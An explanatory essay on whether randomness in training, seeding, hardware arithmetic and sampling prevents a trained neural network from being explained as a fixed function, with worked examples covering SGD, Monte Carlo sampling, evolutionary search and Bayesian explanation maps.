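# Whether randomness in training and sampling prevents a trained model from being explained as a fixed function

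## Where randomness enters a trained model

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple fixed curves, layer after layer. The input might represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output might be scores for "cat" and "dog" or for every word that could come next. The multipliers and added constants are the network's weights. Engineers write the architecture, which is the sequence of operations with the weights left blank, and then run a learning procedure that uses example data to fill them in.

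Training nearly always uses random numbers, and the trained network often uses more of them when it produces an answer. Some writers give this as one reason nobody can explain such systems. In its simplest form, the claim is that random procedures leave nothing fixed to explain. Whether that is true depends on where the random numbers enter and what remains afterwards.

### What a network computes

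Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a small example in *The Token Not Taken*. A customer-support program receives the words "refund order please". The early layers of its network condense them into two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and the last layer scores four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Each step has its own two multipliers and added constant. For looking up the order, the multipliers are 2.0 and 1.0 and the constant is 0, so the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking and −1.0 for denying.

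Practitioners call these raw scores logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Writing z_i for the score of option i, it is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which here comes to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Nothing random has happened so far. Anyone who puts the same words through the same weights gets the same four probabilities. A real language model scores tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has many more layers, but the arithmetic is of this kind.

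The letter θ stands for all the weights together, and f_θ(x) for what the network computes from an input x.

### Learning and operation

Learning means choosing θ, and operation means computing f_θ(x) with θ fixed. A training run is one execution of a learning procedure, from the initial weights to the final ones. A trained model is the architecture together with the final weights of a training run.

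Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, argue for considering a model's learning and operation separately, because people want to know different things about them. They may ask which factors led a system in operation to flag a transaction as suspicious, or how the model learned to give weight to features that look unimportant. Some deployed models keep learning, and each update produces a new θ, so anyone asking for an explanation has to say which version they mean.

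Sabuncu (2020) argues in *Intelligence plays dice* that randomness is essential to machine learning, but observes that after training most models give a deterministic output for a given input, even when that output is a list of probabilities. The exceptions are models that deliberately draw random numbers during evaluation.

Three families of learning procedure matter for what follows, and all of them use random numbers.

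- **Stochastic gradient descent (SGD)** starts from a measure of error on the training examples, the loss. At each step it takes a small, randomly chosen batch of examples, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little that way. SGD and its variants train most modern networks.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)** does not look for one best setting of the weights. It starts from a probability distribution that favours settings which fit the data, and wanders among them, typically by proposing a random change and then accepting or rejecting it. The acceptance rule ensures that in the long run the procedure visits each region of settings about as often as the distribution prescribes, so its product is a series of weight settings.
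- **Evolutionary search** keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random, scores the results and carries the best into the next round. Genetic algorithms belong to this family.

### The sources, from first weight to explanation

Training must start from some set of weights, and the software usually sets these to small random values. Raschka (2024) explains in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that the loss has many separate low points, and that the starting weights affect which one the run ends in.

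The program then shuffles the training examples and divides them into batches, usually in a new order for each epoch (one pass through the training set). In image work, it often also alters the pictures by cropping or flipping them at random (data augmentation). Many runs also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal units to zero at each training step to keep the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Dropout ordinarily stops when training ends. Not every run uses all these sources of randomness. In the language-model runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), only the initial weights and the order of the data were random.

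Hardware is an often overlooked source of randomness. Computers round their sums, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c), and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next because that is faster. In one test of a single operation, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found a difference of 0.003 percent, reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. Switching this behaviour off in the library they used slowed it by roughly 15 percent.

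Summers and Dinneen found that small differences in hardware arithmetic alone made trained classifiers disagree about as much as new initial weights did. They trained 700 small image classifiers, 100 for each source of randomness or combination of sources, holding the other sources constant. The classifiers were about 90 percent accurate. Whichever source varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points, and pairs of classifiers disagreed on an average of 10.5 to 10.7 percent of the test images.

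Training amplifies almost any small disturbance to the weights. In one experiment, researchers trained the same classifier twice with every source of randomness held equal, but changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, on the order of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After three epochs, one copy had an accuracy of 41.27 percent and the other 30.85 percent. By the end of training, their accuracies were 90.12 and 90.0 percent, but their weights still differed. It therefore makes little sense to single out one source of randomness as the cause of variation between runs, since any disturbance that reaches the weights early enough will produce it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. With five language models per condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only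 the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

After training, randomness can enter through the sampler or through the method used to explain the model. The sampler is the rule that chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a language model's probabilities, and it often uses a random number to do so. Greedy decoding instead always takes the token with the highest score, though the output of models run on a company's shared servers can still vary because of differences in the arithmetic. Some methods for explaining a trained model's behaviour also make random draws. LIME alters an input in many ways, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SmoothGrad adds noise to an input many times and averages the resulting maps of which features mattered. Differences between two runs of such a method may therefore come from its random draws rather than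 from the model.

### Seeds and pseudo-random numbers

Almost all the "random" numbers in this list come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks patternless, rather than from physical chance. John von Neumann's 1946 method, for example, squares a four-digit number, pads the result to eight digits, takes the middle four as the next number, and repeats. Starting from 1111, the squares are 01234321, 05489649 and 23970816, so the generator produces 2343, 4896 and 9708. The method is poor because its sequences soon start to repeat, but like its successors, it always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, which is called the random seed.

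A program with a fixed seed repeats its random choices, and it repeats its whole computation provided that everything else stays the same, a condition stated in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes image classifiers with separate seeds for the initial weights, data order and augmentation. With all three fixed, every run produced the same network.

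"Everything else" includes many things, starting with the random number generator. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, gave the seed 42 to several common Python libraries and recorded the first fraction each produced. Python's own generator returned 0.63943. NumPy, a library for numerical work, returned 0.37454 through its older interface and 0.54199 through its newer one, and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, returned 0.88227. In the refund example, the same model with the same seed would take three different actions depending on the library. A common way to build a sampler is to lay the four probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and choose the action whose stretch contains the fraction. Both NumPy values would then select looking up the order, Python's value would fall just past the boundary at 0.637 and select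 escalating the case, and PyTorch's would select asking for clarification.

A seed is also much smaller than the generator state it sets up. The Mersenne Twister, the generator behind Python's built-in random numbers, has a state made up of 624 integers and a position marker, which is why Bertrand and colleagues advise researchers to save the full state. Even saving the full state did not make PyTorch's fractions match those of the original algorithm.

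Rounding is another source of variation, and no seed controls it. According to the PyTorch manual page *Reproducibility* (2026), identical seeds may give different results on another release, on another platform, or on a GPU instead of a CPU. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), a guide to a set of fine-tuning experiments, describes a typical case of partial reproducibility. A second run with the same seeds recreates the data and its splits exactly but may not recreate every weight, because the code does not force the GPU to use deterministic operations.

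*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports zero disagreement between runs on ordinary processors once randomness was removed from the training algorithm, and describes the differences that remained on other hardware as unavoidable. "Unavoidable" now looks too strong, because PyTorch has a setting that substitutes deterministic operations where they exist and stops with an error where it has none. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes a training framework that repeats experiments bit for bit, although moving to different hardware yields only statistically similar results. Exact repetition of a training run is therefore possible in a controlled setting, though training is slower, and is easily lost outside that setting.

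### Three questions in the word "explain"

Suppose a bank's network has flagged a transfer, and someone asks for an explanation. They could be asking any of three questions, which the later sections cover in the order given here.

An explanation of why a model gives a particular output has to come from the architecture, θ and the details of the transfer, plus the sampler if the output involved one. The history of θ is not part of that explanation. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models trained as tutors, illustrates this. The researchers did not fix the training seed, so nobody can repeat their training bit for bit, but the weights they released reproduce every reported analysis exactly.

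An explanation of why training produced a particular model must cover the data, the learning procedure, the initial weights and the order of the batches. Losing the random seed seriously hinders this kind of explanation. Bertrand and colleagues imagine a researcher whose runs mostly reach between 91 and 94 percent accuracy, except for one that reaches 74. The cause could be an unlucky shuffle, bad initial weights or dropout, but the researcher has no systematic way to find out without being able to repeat the run and vary one ingredient at a time.

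No single θ can show what models trained the same way have in common, however well someone understands it, because the question concerns all the models that the same procedure could have produced. This limit also applies to *The learner who does not learn*. Its researchers trained one model per condition, and they concede that they cannot tell small differences between conditions from the noise of random initial weights. They rest their main finding on its size, because the tutoring behaviour collapsed in every case, in every condition.

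*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds, at successive points in training. The models' predictions first converged sharply, then diverged sharply. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' never did. Agreement was higher for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of" than for rare tokens and content words. How closely such models agree therefore depends on their size, how long they have trained, and which words are compared.

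## Whether randomness is what makes a model hard to explain

In published claims that randomness makes AI systems opaque, it is usually listed with other causes, such as the number of weights or the difficulty of the mathematics. Either of those alone could make a model hard to explain. Finding out what randomness contributes therefore requires examining cases where it is the only one of these causes present, as well as cases where only the others are.

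### The claim in print

Abdulrahman Baqais, Zubair Baig and Marthie Grobler make the claim most plainly, in a paper that ranks AI systems from most to least transparent. The ranking has eight levels, and every system in the bottom four uses random numbers. Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018) included the paper in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, a workshop collection.

| Level | Random numbers | Architecture | Concept | Examples |
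|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | simple | simple | naive Bayes, which weighs each feature separately |
| 2 | no | simple | simple | decision trees, which ask a series of questions |
| 3 | no | simple | hard | linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with a weighted sum |
| 4 | no | simple | hard | fuzzy logic, whose rules can be partly true |
| 5 | yes | simple | simple | hill climbing, which keeps random changes that improve a score |
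| 6 | yes | simple | hard | support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes; shallow neural networks |
| 7 | yes | complex | simple | random forests, in which many decision trees vote |
| 8 | yes | complex | hard | deep learning |

Levels 1 and 2 differ only in the number of iterations, as do levels 3 and 4. Every system in the ranking with a complex architecture also uses random numbers. Deep learning ranks last, but it differs from a decision tree in architecture, concept and randomness, so we can't tell from its rank which of these makes it opaque. Two comparisons do isolate randomness. Hill climbing ranks below naive Bayes and decision trees, and support vector machines and shallow networks rank below linear discriminant analysis and fuzzy logic. Baqais, Baig and Grobler assign these ranks by definition and don't test whether people find the random methods harder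 to follow.

Most of the reasons they give elsewhere in the paper suggest that randomness is not what makes a model hard to explain. They grant that Bayesian methods involve randomness, but call them "not opaque" because mathematical functions express their inner workings. They say deep networks are uninterpretable because the mathematics is complex and the networks have many nodes, layers and connections.

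They also argue that AI systems do not always decide deterministically, and that this makes an outcome "almost impossible to challenge". Their example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They report that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants (43 percent against 23), and that neither the defendants nor the courts could see why. Nothing in this account involves randomness. The calculation was hidden, and a hidden formula is just as hard to challenge if it returns the same score every time. One defendant did contest his score, arguing that the program had taken his gender into account.

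Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare neural networks with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1977 to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The program had to check 1,834 graphs (sets of points joined by lines). It ran for over a month, and nobody could read through all its steps, but Appel and Haken could say at any moment which graph it was checking and how. People generally cannot do this for a trained network. Duede and Davey attribute the difference largely to the network's high dimensionality and nonlinearity, and also to the "autonomous, error-driven, and semi-stochastic processes of weight assignment". They describe the training procedure itself as transparent, and note that students in a first machine-learning course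 often have to program it.

Suppose an engineer trains a network to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and a second engineer gets the same weights by a method that uses no random numbers. The two networks perform the same arithmetic on every graph, so they are equally hard to follow. Duede and Davey could reply that Appel and Haken put each step into their program for a reason, whereas nobody chose the network's weights. That difference is real, but a deterministic procedure that adjusts weights to reduce errors would also produce weights that nobody chose. The words "autonomous" and "error-driven" therefore describe the difference, and "semi-stochastic" adds nothing to it.

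Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, distinguish the transparency of a model, of its design choices, and of the algorithm that produces it. They consider a neural network transparent as a model in the limited sense that its structure has a mathematical formula, and they say that SGD "can be easily written down". But because a second run usually ends in a different local minimum of the loss, they consider the algorithm not transparent to that extent.

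Their discussion of kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with stored examples, shows that little of this complaint depends on random numbers. In the cases they describe, such a method has a single best solution that anyone can reproduce. They list SGD and early stopping among the shortcuts that can prevent this. Early stopping needs no random numbers, but it halts the calculation before it reaches the best solution, so the result depends on when it halts. Support vector machines are also kernel methods, which makes their place among the random systems in the 2018 ranking questionable. The claim by Roscher and colleagues is the best supported of those considered here, but it concerns why training produced one model rather than another, not whether anyone can understand the resulting model.

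### A fixed table and a fair coin

Two toy systems show that being deterministic and being explainable are different properties. The first is a table of all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s. Beside each string is a 0 or 1, chosen by a single toss of a fair coin when the table was made. The system answers any input by looking up its row, so it is completely deterministic, but the only explanation for why 0110100111 gives 1 is that its row contains a 1.

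A shorter description might exist if the tosses happened to fall into a pattern, but a counting argument shows that this is rare. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a program of k bits or fewer, because there are no more programs than that. A description that saves at least 10 bits on the table has at most 1,014 bits, so at most 2¹⁰¹⁵ − 1 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ equally likely tables can have one. That share is below 2⁻⁹, or one in 512. For a saving of at least 20 bits, it is below one in 500,000. The argument works for any description language chosen before the coin tosses.

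Another table of the same size can be easy to explain. If each row contains a 1 exactly when its input has an odd number of 1s, that rule describes all 1,024 entries. Both tables are deterministic, and this one is easier to explain only because its entries follow a pattern.

The second toy system is the coin itself. Each toss gives heads or tails with equal probability, whatever happened before. This fully describes how the coin behaves, although no toss is predictable. A particular toss of a metal coin comes up heads because of how the coin left the hand, and a simulated toss because of the number the generator supplied. These causes explain individual tosses but add nothing to the description of the system.

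A random system can also need a long description. Suppose each of the 1,024 inputs has its own coin, and the coins' chances of heads follow no pattern. A full description must then list 1,024 percentages. But the list would be just as long if the system reported the percentage for each input instead of tossing a coin.

Part of the claim's appeal may come from two meanings of "random". Rao states that random functions are inherently unexplainable, because any much simpler account of them must contain substantial error. A random function in this sense is one whose outputs follow no pattern, like the table of coin tosses, though it can still give the same output for the same input every time. When people call SGD random, they mean that it uses random draws. Random draws can produce a function with no pattern, as they did for the table, but training also moves the weights towards a better fit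 with the data. If the data contain a pattern, the model can learn it.

### Random search with readable results

Evolutionary search uses random numbers throughout, and often returns models that a person can read. Its branches include genetic programming, where the candidate models are formulas or short programs, and learning classifier systems, where they are usually sets of if-then rules.

In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) survey such methods and recommend them for making understandable models. The models are readable because the search builds them from readable parts and researchers keep them small. Evolved programs otherwise tend to "bloat", or grow without working better, so researchers reward short rule sets, edit the rules, or search for accuracy and simplicity together. Some have also combined evolution with trial-and-error learning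 to produce decision trees that control an agent's actions.

The same kind of search, with the same use of random numbers, can return a formula of one line or, with bloat, one of several pages, and only the short one is easy to follow. Zhou and colleagues define interpretability as a person's ability to follow a model's decisions unaided, and say that it declines as a model grows, whether the model is a decision tree or a neural network.

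Some problems may still have no readable solution. Zhou and colleagues argue that each problem requires some minimum complexity for a given accuracy, so a small tree may be easy to read but inaccurate. Their examples show that random search does not by itself make a model opaque, but they give no reason to expect that a large language model has a short equivalent.

Duede and Davey describe a case in which random search and an opaque model together produced something that people could check. The problem was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For lists of eight digits, the largest known set had 496 members. Researchers asked a language model to write Python programs that construct such sets, ran and scored the programs, and stored the ones that worked. They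 then gave the model random samples of the stored programs as a starting point for new ones. This process eventually produced a program that constructs a set of 512. Mathematicians verified the set without needing to understand the language model or know which random draws had led to the program.

Random search can even help people understand an existing model. In *Multi-objective analysis of computational models*, Doncieux, Liénard and colleagues (2015) say that scientific simulations are opaque mainly because their calculations are too complex for anyone to handle without a computer. They propose running an evolutionary search over a simulation's settings, with at least two conflicting goals, and then looking for regularities among the best compromises. In one example, they study how speed trades off against energy use in a flapping-wing robot and which settings matter most. The search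 gives a somewhat different set of compromises each time, so they compare several runs.

### Training without random batches

If randomness made neural networks hard to explain, removing it from training should make them easier to explain. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed nearly all of it to test whether networks need the noise from randomly chosen batches to perform well on new data, as many researchers believed.

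The researchers trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. With ordinary SGD, using random batches of 128 pictures, the network reached 95.70 percent accuracy. When they computed every step from all 50,000 pictures and left the other settings alone, accuracy fell to 75.42 percent. Most of this drop came from settings that suited small batches. Training for ten times as many steps, with a gentler step-size schedule, raised accuracy to 87.36 percent, and also capping the size of the gradient raised it to 93.85 percent.

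To close the remaining gap, Geiping and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that SGD favours weights at which the gradient is small on each batch. The penalty made this preference explicit by discouraging large gradients on fixed groups of pictures. With the penalty and a higher learning rate, the network reached 95.68 percent, practically the same as with SGD.

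The pictures were still randomly cropped and flipped during training. Without these alterations, the full-batch method reached 89.17 percent accuracy, against 84.32 for SGD with its usual settings and 90.07 with better ones. The researchers then made ten altered versions of every picture in advance and trained on this fixed, larger collection. Full-batch training now reached 95.11 percent and SGD 95.20. The initial weights and the alterations were still chosen at random, but once they were set, training followed a single course, apart from differences in rounding and implementation.

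The experiment measured accuracy, and Geiping and colleagues offer it as evidence about generalisation, so its bearing on explanation is indirect, though fairly clear. The network trained without random batches has the same layers and number of weights as its SGD counterpart, and its weights are also unlabelled. Someone who wants to know why it classifies a picture as a frog has to work through just as much arithmetic. Full-batch training might still arrange a network's internal features in a way that makes them easier for some explanation method to identify, and only a direct comparison could settle that. Plots of how the loss changes around the final weights do not suggest a large difference, since the modified training reproduced the general shape found with SGD.

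### A definition that includes random outputs

Many models use random numbers when they answer, as well as during training, so the same question can receive different answers. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, still treat such a model as a function by counting the random numbers as a second input.

In their definition, an AI consists of two programs. The main program, f, takes an input x and a string of random digits u, and returns an output f(u, x). The system builds u by starting with an empty string and drawing one digit at a time until the second program accepts the string as complete. Then f computes the output. The digits are the only source of randomness, so f always returns the same output for the same u and x.

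The definition covers ordinary deterministic programs, which accept the empty string and draw no random digits. Diffusion image generators, which turn noise into a picture step by step, often use a fixed number of digits. A language model uses a fixed number for each token and continues until it meets a stopping condition, such as an end-of-text token.

The refund program from the previous section fits the definition. Suppose the system draws one whole number from 0 to 999. The program looks up the order if the number is from 0 to 636, escalates the case if it is from 637 to 838, asks for clarification if it is from 839 to 980, and denies the request if it is from 981 to 999. Each number leads to one action, and the ranges contain 637, 202, 142 and 19 of the 1,000 numbers, which gives the four probabilities found earlier.

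In general, if each digit has n equally likely values, the probability that system A gives output y for input x is

Q_A(y | x) = Σ_u n^(−|u|) · 1[f(u, x) = y].

The sum runs over all accepted strings u, |u| is the number of digits in u, and the bracket equals 1 if u leads to y and 0 otherwise.

Suzuki and Wang prove that Q_A is always computable, which means that a program can calculate its values to any desired precision. Their definition requires that, for any input and any small margin, one can calculate a length within which the system will almost certainly have stopped. A program can therefore try every string up to that length, run f on the accepted ones and add up the probabilities. The probability it leaves out is smaller than the margin. This would take impractically long for a language model, but it is possible in principle.

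A model with random outputs is therefore described by a fixed function, Q_A, that returns probabilities. Explaining the model's behaviour means explaining Q_A. The same holds for the model's internal workings, because one can include the values of its internal units in the output and apply the definition again.

### The length of a complete explanation

Suzuki and Wang then ask how short a completely faithful explanation of Q_A can be, meaning a text from which a fixed interpreting program can calculate every probability to any precision. The model's own code and weights count as an explanation, but a serial number that uniquely identifies the model does not, because nobody could calculate anything from it.

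Their main result links three quantities. The first is the model's performance on a correct output y, measured as −log Q_A(y | x). With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 bits if the model gives y a probability of 1, and 3 bits if it gives y a probability of 1/8, so lower is better. Next comes the length of the explanation, |e_x| characters, each taking up at most L bits. The third quantity is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. For every input and output,

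−log Q_A(y | x) + L|e_x| + 2 log(L|e_x| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. Averaging over the inputs and correct outputs that occur in an environment gives the same relation between average performance, average length and average complexity.

The inequality rests on an idea from data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to give likely outputs short codes and unlikely outputs long ones. The code for y then takes about −log Q_A(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code are enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces y. The logarithm of the length accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

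Suppose the task is to print one particular table of 1,024 patternless bits, and a model does so perfectly. Its performance term is 0, while the complexity of the output is almost certainly above 1,014 bits, so a completely faithful explanation must have roughly 1,000 bits, leaving the constant aside. Now suppose the correct output is a new series of 1,024 coin tosses each time. The output's average complexity is again about 1,024 bits, but the best possible model gives every series a probability of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so the performance term is also 1,024 bits and the explanation can be a single line. Here the deterministic model needs a much longer explanation than the random one. The inequality has no separate term for randomness in the model, and it applies equally to models that draw no random digits.

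Suzuki and Wang conclude from the inequality that a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They do not define interpretability. They argue only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, since people can read and remember only so much. That is enough for an impossibility proof, because ruling out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones. But a short explanation may still be uninterpretable. For example, a generator and its seed briefly describe a table of pseudo-random entries, but someone who studied the entries would probably see no pattern in them.

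To show how much length matters, Suzuki and Wang consider a model with 7 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 56 billion bits in total. A person reading at normal speed without ever pausing would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading all the weights would take around 14 years. The weights themselves are therefore useless as an explanation for human readers, but a much shorter faithful explanation may still exist.

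The inequality often gives a much weaker limit. C(y | x) can never greatly exceed the length of the output, because a program can contain the output and print it. If someone consults the 1,024-row table one row at a time, each output is a single bit, and the inequality puts almost no limit on the explanation, even though the whole table still has no short description. Asking for many outputs at once gives a stronger limit, as in the printing example. But nobody can calculate the limit for a real environment. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure of complexity is practically impossible to compute, and they hypothesize that tasks such as producing natural language are complex enough. Their evidence is that text generation did not work well until large models arrived.

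The theorem rules out only completely faithful explanations. It does not rule out an explanation that gives one slightly wrong probability for one rare input, and Suzuki and Wang leave the question of how good an incomplete explanation can be to future work. Rao similarly finds that an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, but that an explanation covering only a limited region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there. Such an explanation may be enough for a bank that wants to know why its network flagged one transfer.

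## Fixing the weights after gradient descent, Monte Carlo sampling or evolutionary search

Even an explanation of one flagged transfer has to be about one particular function. If the bank trained its network with SGD, it has a single set of weights. With MCMC it would have hundreds of sets, and with evolutionary search it might have a population of candidates. Someone has to decide how to turn multiple sets or candidates into a system that gives answers, and different decisions produce different functions.

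### Gradient descent

Written as a formula, one step of SGD is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L(θ_t, B_t).

Here B_t is the batch at step t, L is the average loss on it, and the gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. The step size η sets how far the weights move. The formula gives only one result for a given batch.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write a whole training run as θ = T(θ_0, U), where θ_0 is the initial weights, U is every random choice made during training, and T depends on the training data. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who have the learning algorithm, its settings, the data and the code already have a complete representation of how the weights change, although they may be unable to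 predict the final weights.

A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, can illustrate the effect of the random choices. Training starts at w = 0 and uses two examples, (1, 1) and (1, 3), each giving an input x and its correct output y. The loss is ½(wx − y)², so its gradient is (wx − y)x. The step size is 0.5, and the run uses each example once, in batches of one.

If (1, 1) comes first, the weight moves to 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5 and then to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.5 − 3) = 1.75. If (1, 3) comes first, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.5 − 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.25.

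The shuffle determines whether the trained model is f(x) = 1.75x or f(x) = 1.25x. For an input of 2, the first always gives 3.5 and the second always gives 2.5. Anyone who knows the weight is 1.75 can calculate all of that model's outputs without knowing which example came first. They could not work out the order from the weight, since a single step on the example (1, 3.5) would also have moved the weight from 0 to 1.75.

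A saved training file often contains more than θ. For instance, Adam, a common variant of SGD, keeps running averages of past gradients. Engineers need these to resume training, but not to compute f_θ(x).

### Monte Carlo sampling

MCMC samples from a distribution called the posterior, which reflects both the data and a prior assumption, such as that weights are usually small. A network with this distribution over its weights, instead of a single setting, is called a Bayesian neural network.

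Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, describe a recent MCMC method. They train several networks in the ordinary way and start one chain of samples from each. Every chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps, which they discard, and then 10,000 more, of which they keep every tenth or every hundredth. That leaves 1,000 or 100 weight vectors per chain. To save time they skip the usual acceptance rule and rely on small steps to keep the error low, so the samples follow the posterior only approximately. With K chains and S retained samples in each, the system predicts

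p(y | x) = (1/KS) Σ_k Σ_s p(y | x, θ^(k,s)),

which is the plain average of all the networks' probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, this average was 92.5 percent accurate for a network with 61,706 weights, and ordinary single networks were 89.0 percent accurate. Keeping 100 samples from one chain of that network means storing about 6.2 million numbers. The largest network they tested had 106,190 weights, far fewer than a language model has.

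We can also use the samples in ways other than averaging. Suppose a network gives the probability of fraud as σ(wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chain has produced three weights, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the input is x = 2. The bank flags any transfer whose probability of fraud is above 0.9.

| System | Output at x = 2 | Flags the transfer? |
|---|---|---|
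| One retained sample, w = 1.2 | 0.917 | always |
| Average prediction over the stored set | 0.877 | never |
| Mean of the three weights, w = 1.0 | 0.881 | never |
| Fresh draw from the three weights at each query | 0.832, 0.881 or 0.917, equally often | one time in three |

The first three systems are fixed functions. The average prediction is equivalent to one larger network that runs three parts side by side and averages their outputs. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) uses the usual name for this, the Bayesian model average. The fresh draw returns varying outputs, but Suzuki and Wang's definition covers it, with the choice of weight as the random number. Its fixed function returns the probability of each output, here one third for each of three values.

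Averaging the weights gives a different result from averaging the predictions, because σ is curved. The difference is only 0.004 here but can be very large in a real network. Two networks may learn the same two features in swapped positions, with one network's stripe detector where the other has its spot detector. Averaging their weights then produces two units that each detect neither feature very well.

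### Explaining many networks at once

An explanation method works on any one of the retained samples as it would on a network trained by SGD. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) starts from this and considers methods that return a relevance map, which scores each pixel or other input feature. Fixed weights give a fixed map, so a distribution over weights gives a distribution over maps, and the problem is how to report that distribution.

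The simplest report is the average map, and *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines a Bayesian explanation this way, as the expected relevance of each feature. Bykov and colleagues prove that, for several methods, the average of the explanations is also the explanation of the average prediction. One of these methods is the plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. In the fraud example, the three networks have gradients of 0.112, 0.105 and 0.092 at x = 2. Their mean is 0.103, which is also the gradient of the averaged prediction. Using the mean weight instead gives 0.105. The proof also covers integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the real one, and a simple form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers. This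 result saves a good deal of memory, since the researcher can explain one sampled network at a time instead of holding all of them at once.

The result holds for linear methods, which explain a sum of functions by adding up their separate explanations, but it generally fails for others. Chen and colleagues note that it fails for LIME and for Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal image features by their gradients. If a method explains logits, the average map explains the average logit, which may not correspond to the system's answer. In the fraud example, the average logit is 2.0, which σ turns into 0.881, but the system's actual answer is 0.877.

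An average can also hide disagreement. When Bykov and colleagues clustered the maps that one network with dropout produced for a single picture of trousers, they found seven groups, each with its own pattern of relevant pixels. So they also report percentiles, an idea from their earlier paper *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020). They take the 5th percentile of each pixel's sampled scores to make a map they call the intersection, and the 95th percentile to make one they call the union. A pixel with a clearly positive score in the intersection map matters in about 95 percent of the sampled networks.

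They tested this on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, where only the digit should matter. With 100 separately trained networks, 99.99 percent of the positive relevance in the intersection map fell on the digit, compared with 93.6 percent for the average map and 77.4 percent for the union. The union covered the whole digit much better. Another measure tested how well the relevance scores rank digit pixels above background pixels, with 0.5 expected from random scores. The union reached 0.88, the average 0.50 and the intersection 0.16. The intersection's result is probably so low because relevance scores vary most on the digit, so their low percentiles there are often well below the near-zero scores of the background.

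The intersection did not always do better. When the researchers built the distribution with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network's weights, 78.3 percent of the intersection's positive relevance fell on the digit, compared with 84.6 percent for an ordinary explanation of the mean weights.

The most convincing example of using percentiles involves horse photographs. Many of the training pictures of horses had a watermark in the bottom left corner, which classifiers are known to use. The watermark still had high relevance in the 5th-percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks used it despite having different weights.

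Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) apply the same idea to electricity grids in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*. They take a network that recognises faults in a voltage signal and turn it into a distribution of networks without retraining it. Three networks drawn from this distribution all correctly identified a signal with both a flicker and a sag (a temporary drop in voltage), but their relevance maps disagreed about whether the flicker, the sag or both had led to the answer. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell whether a single explanation is an artifact of one particular model.

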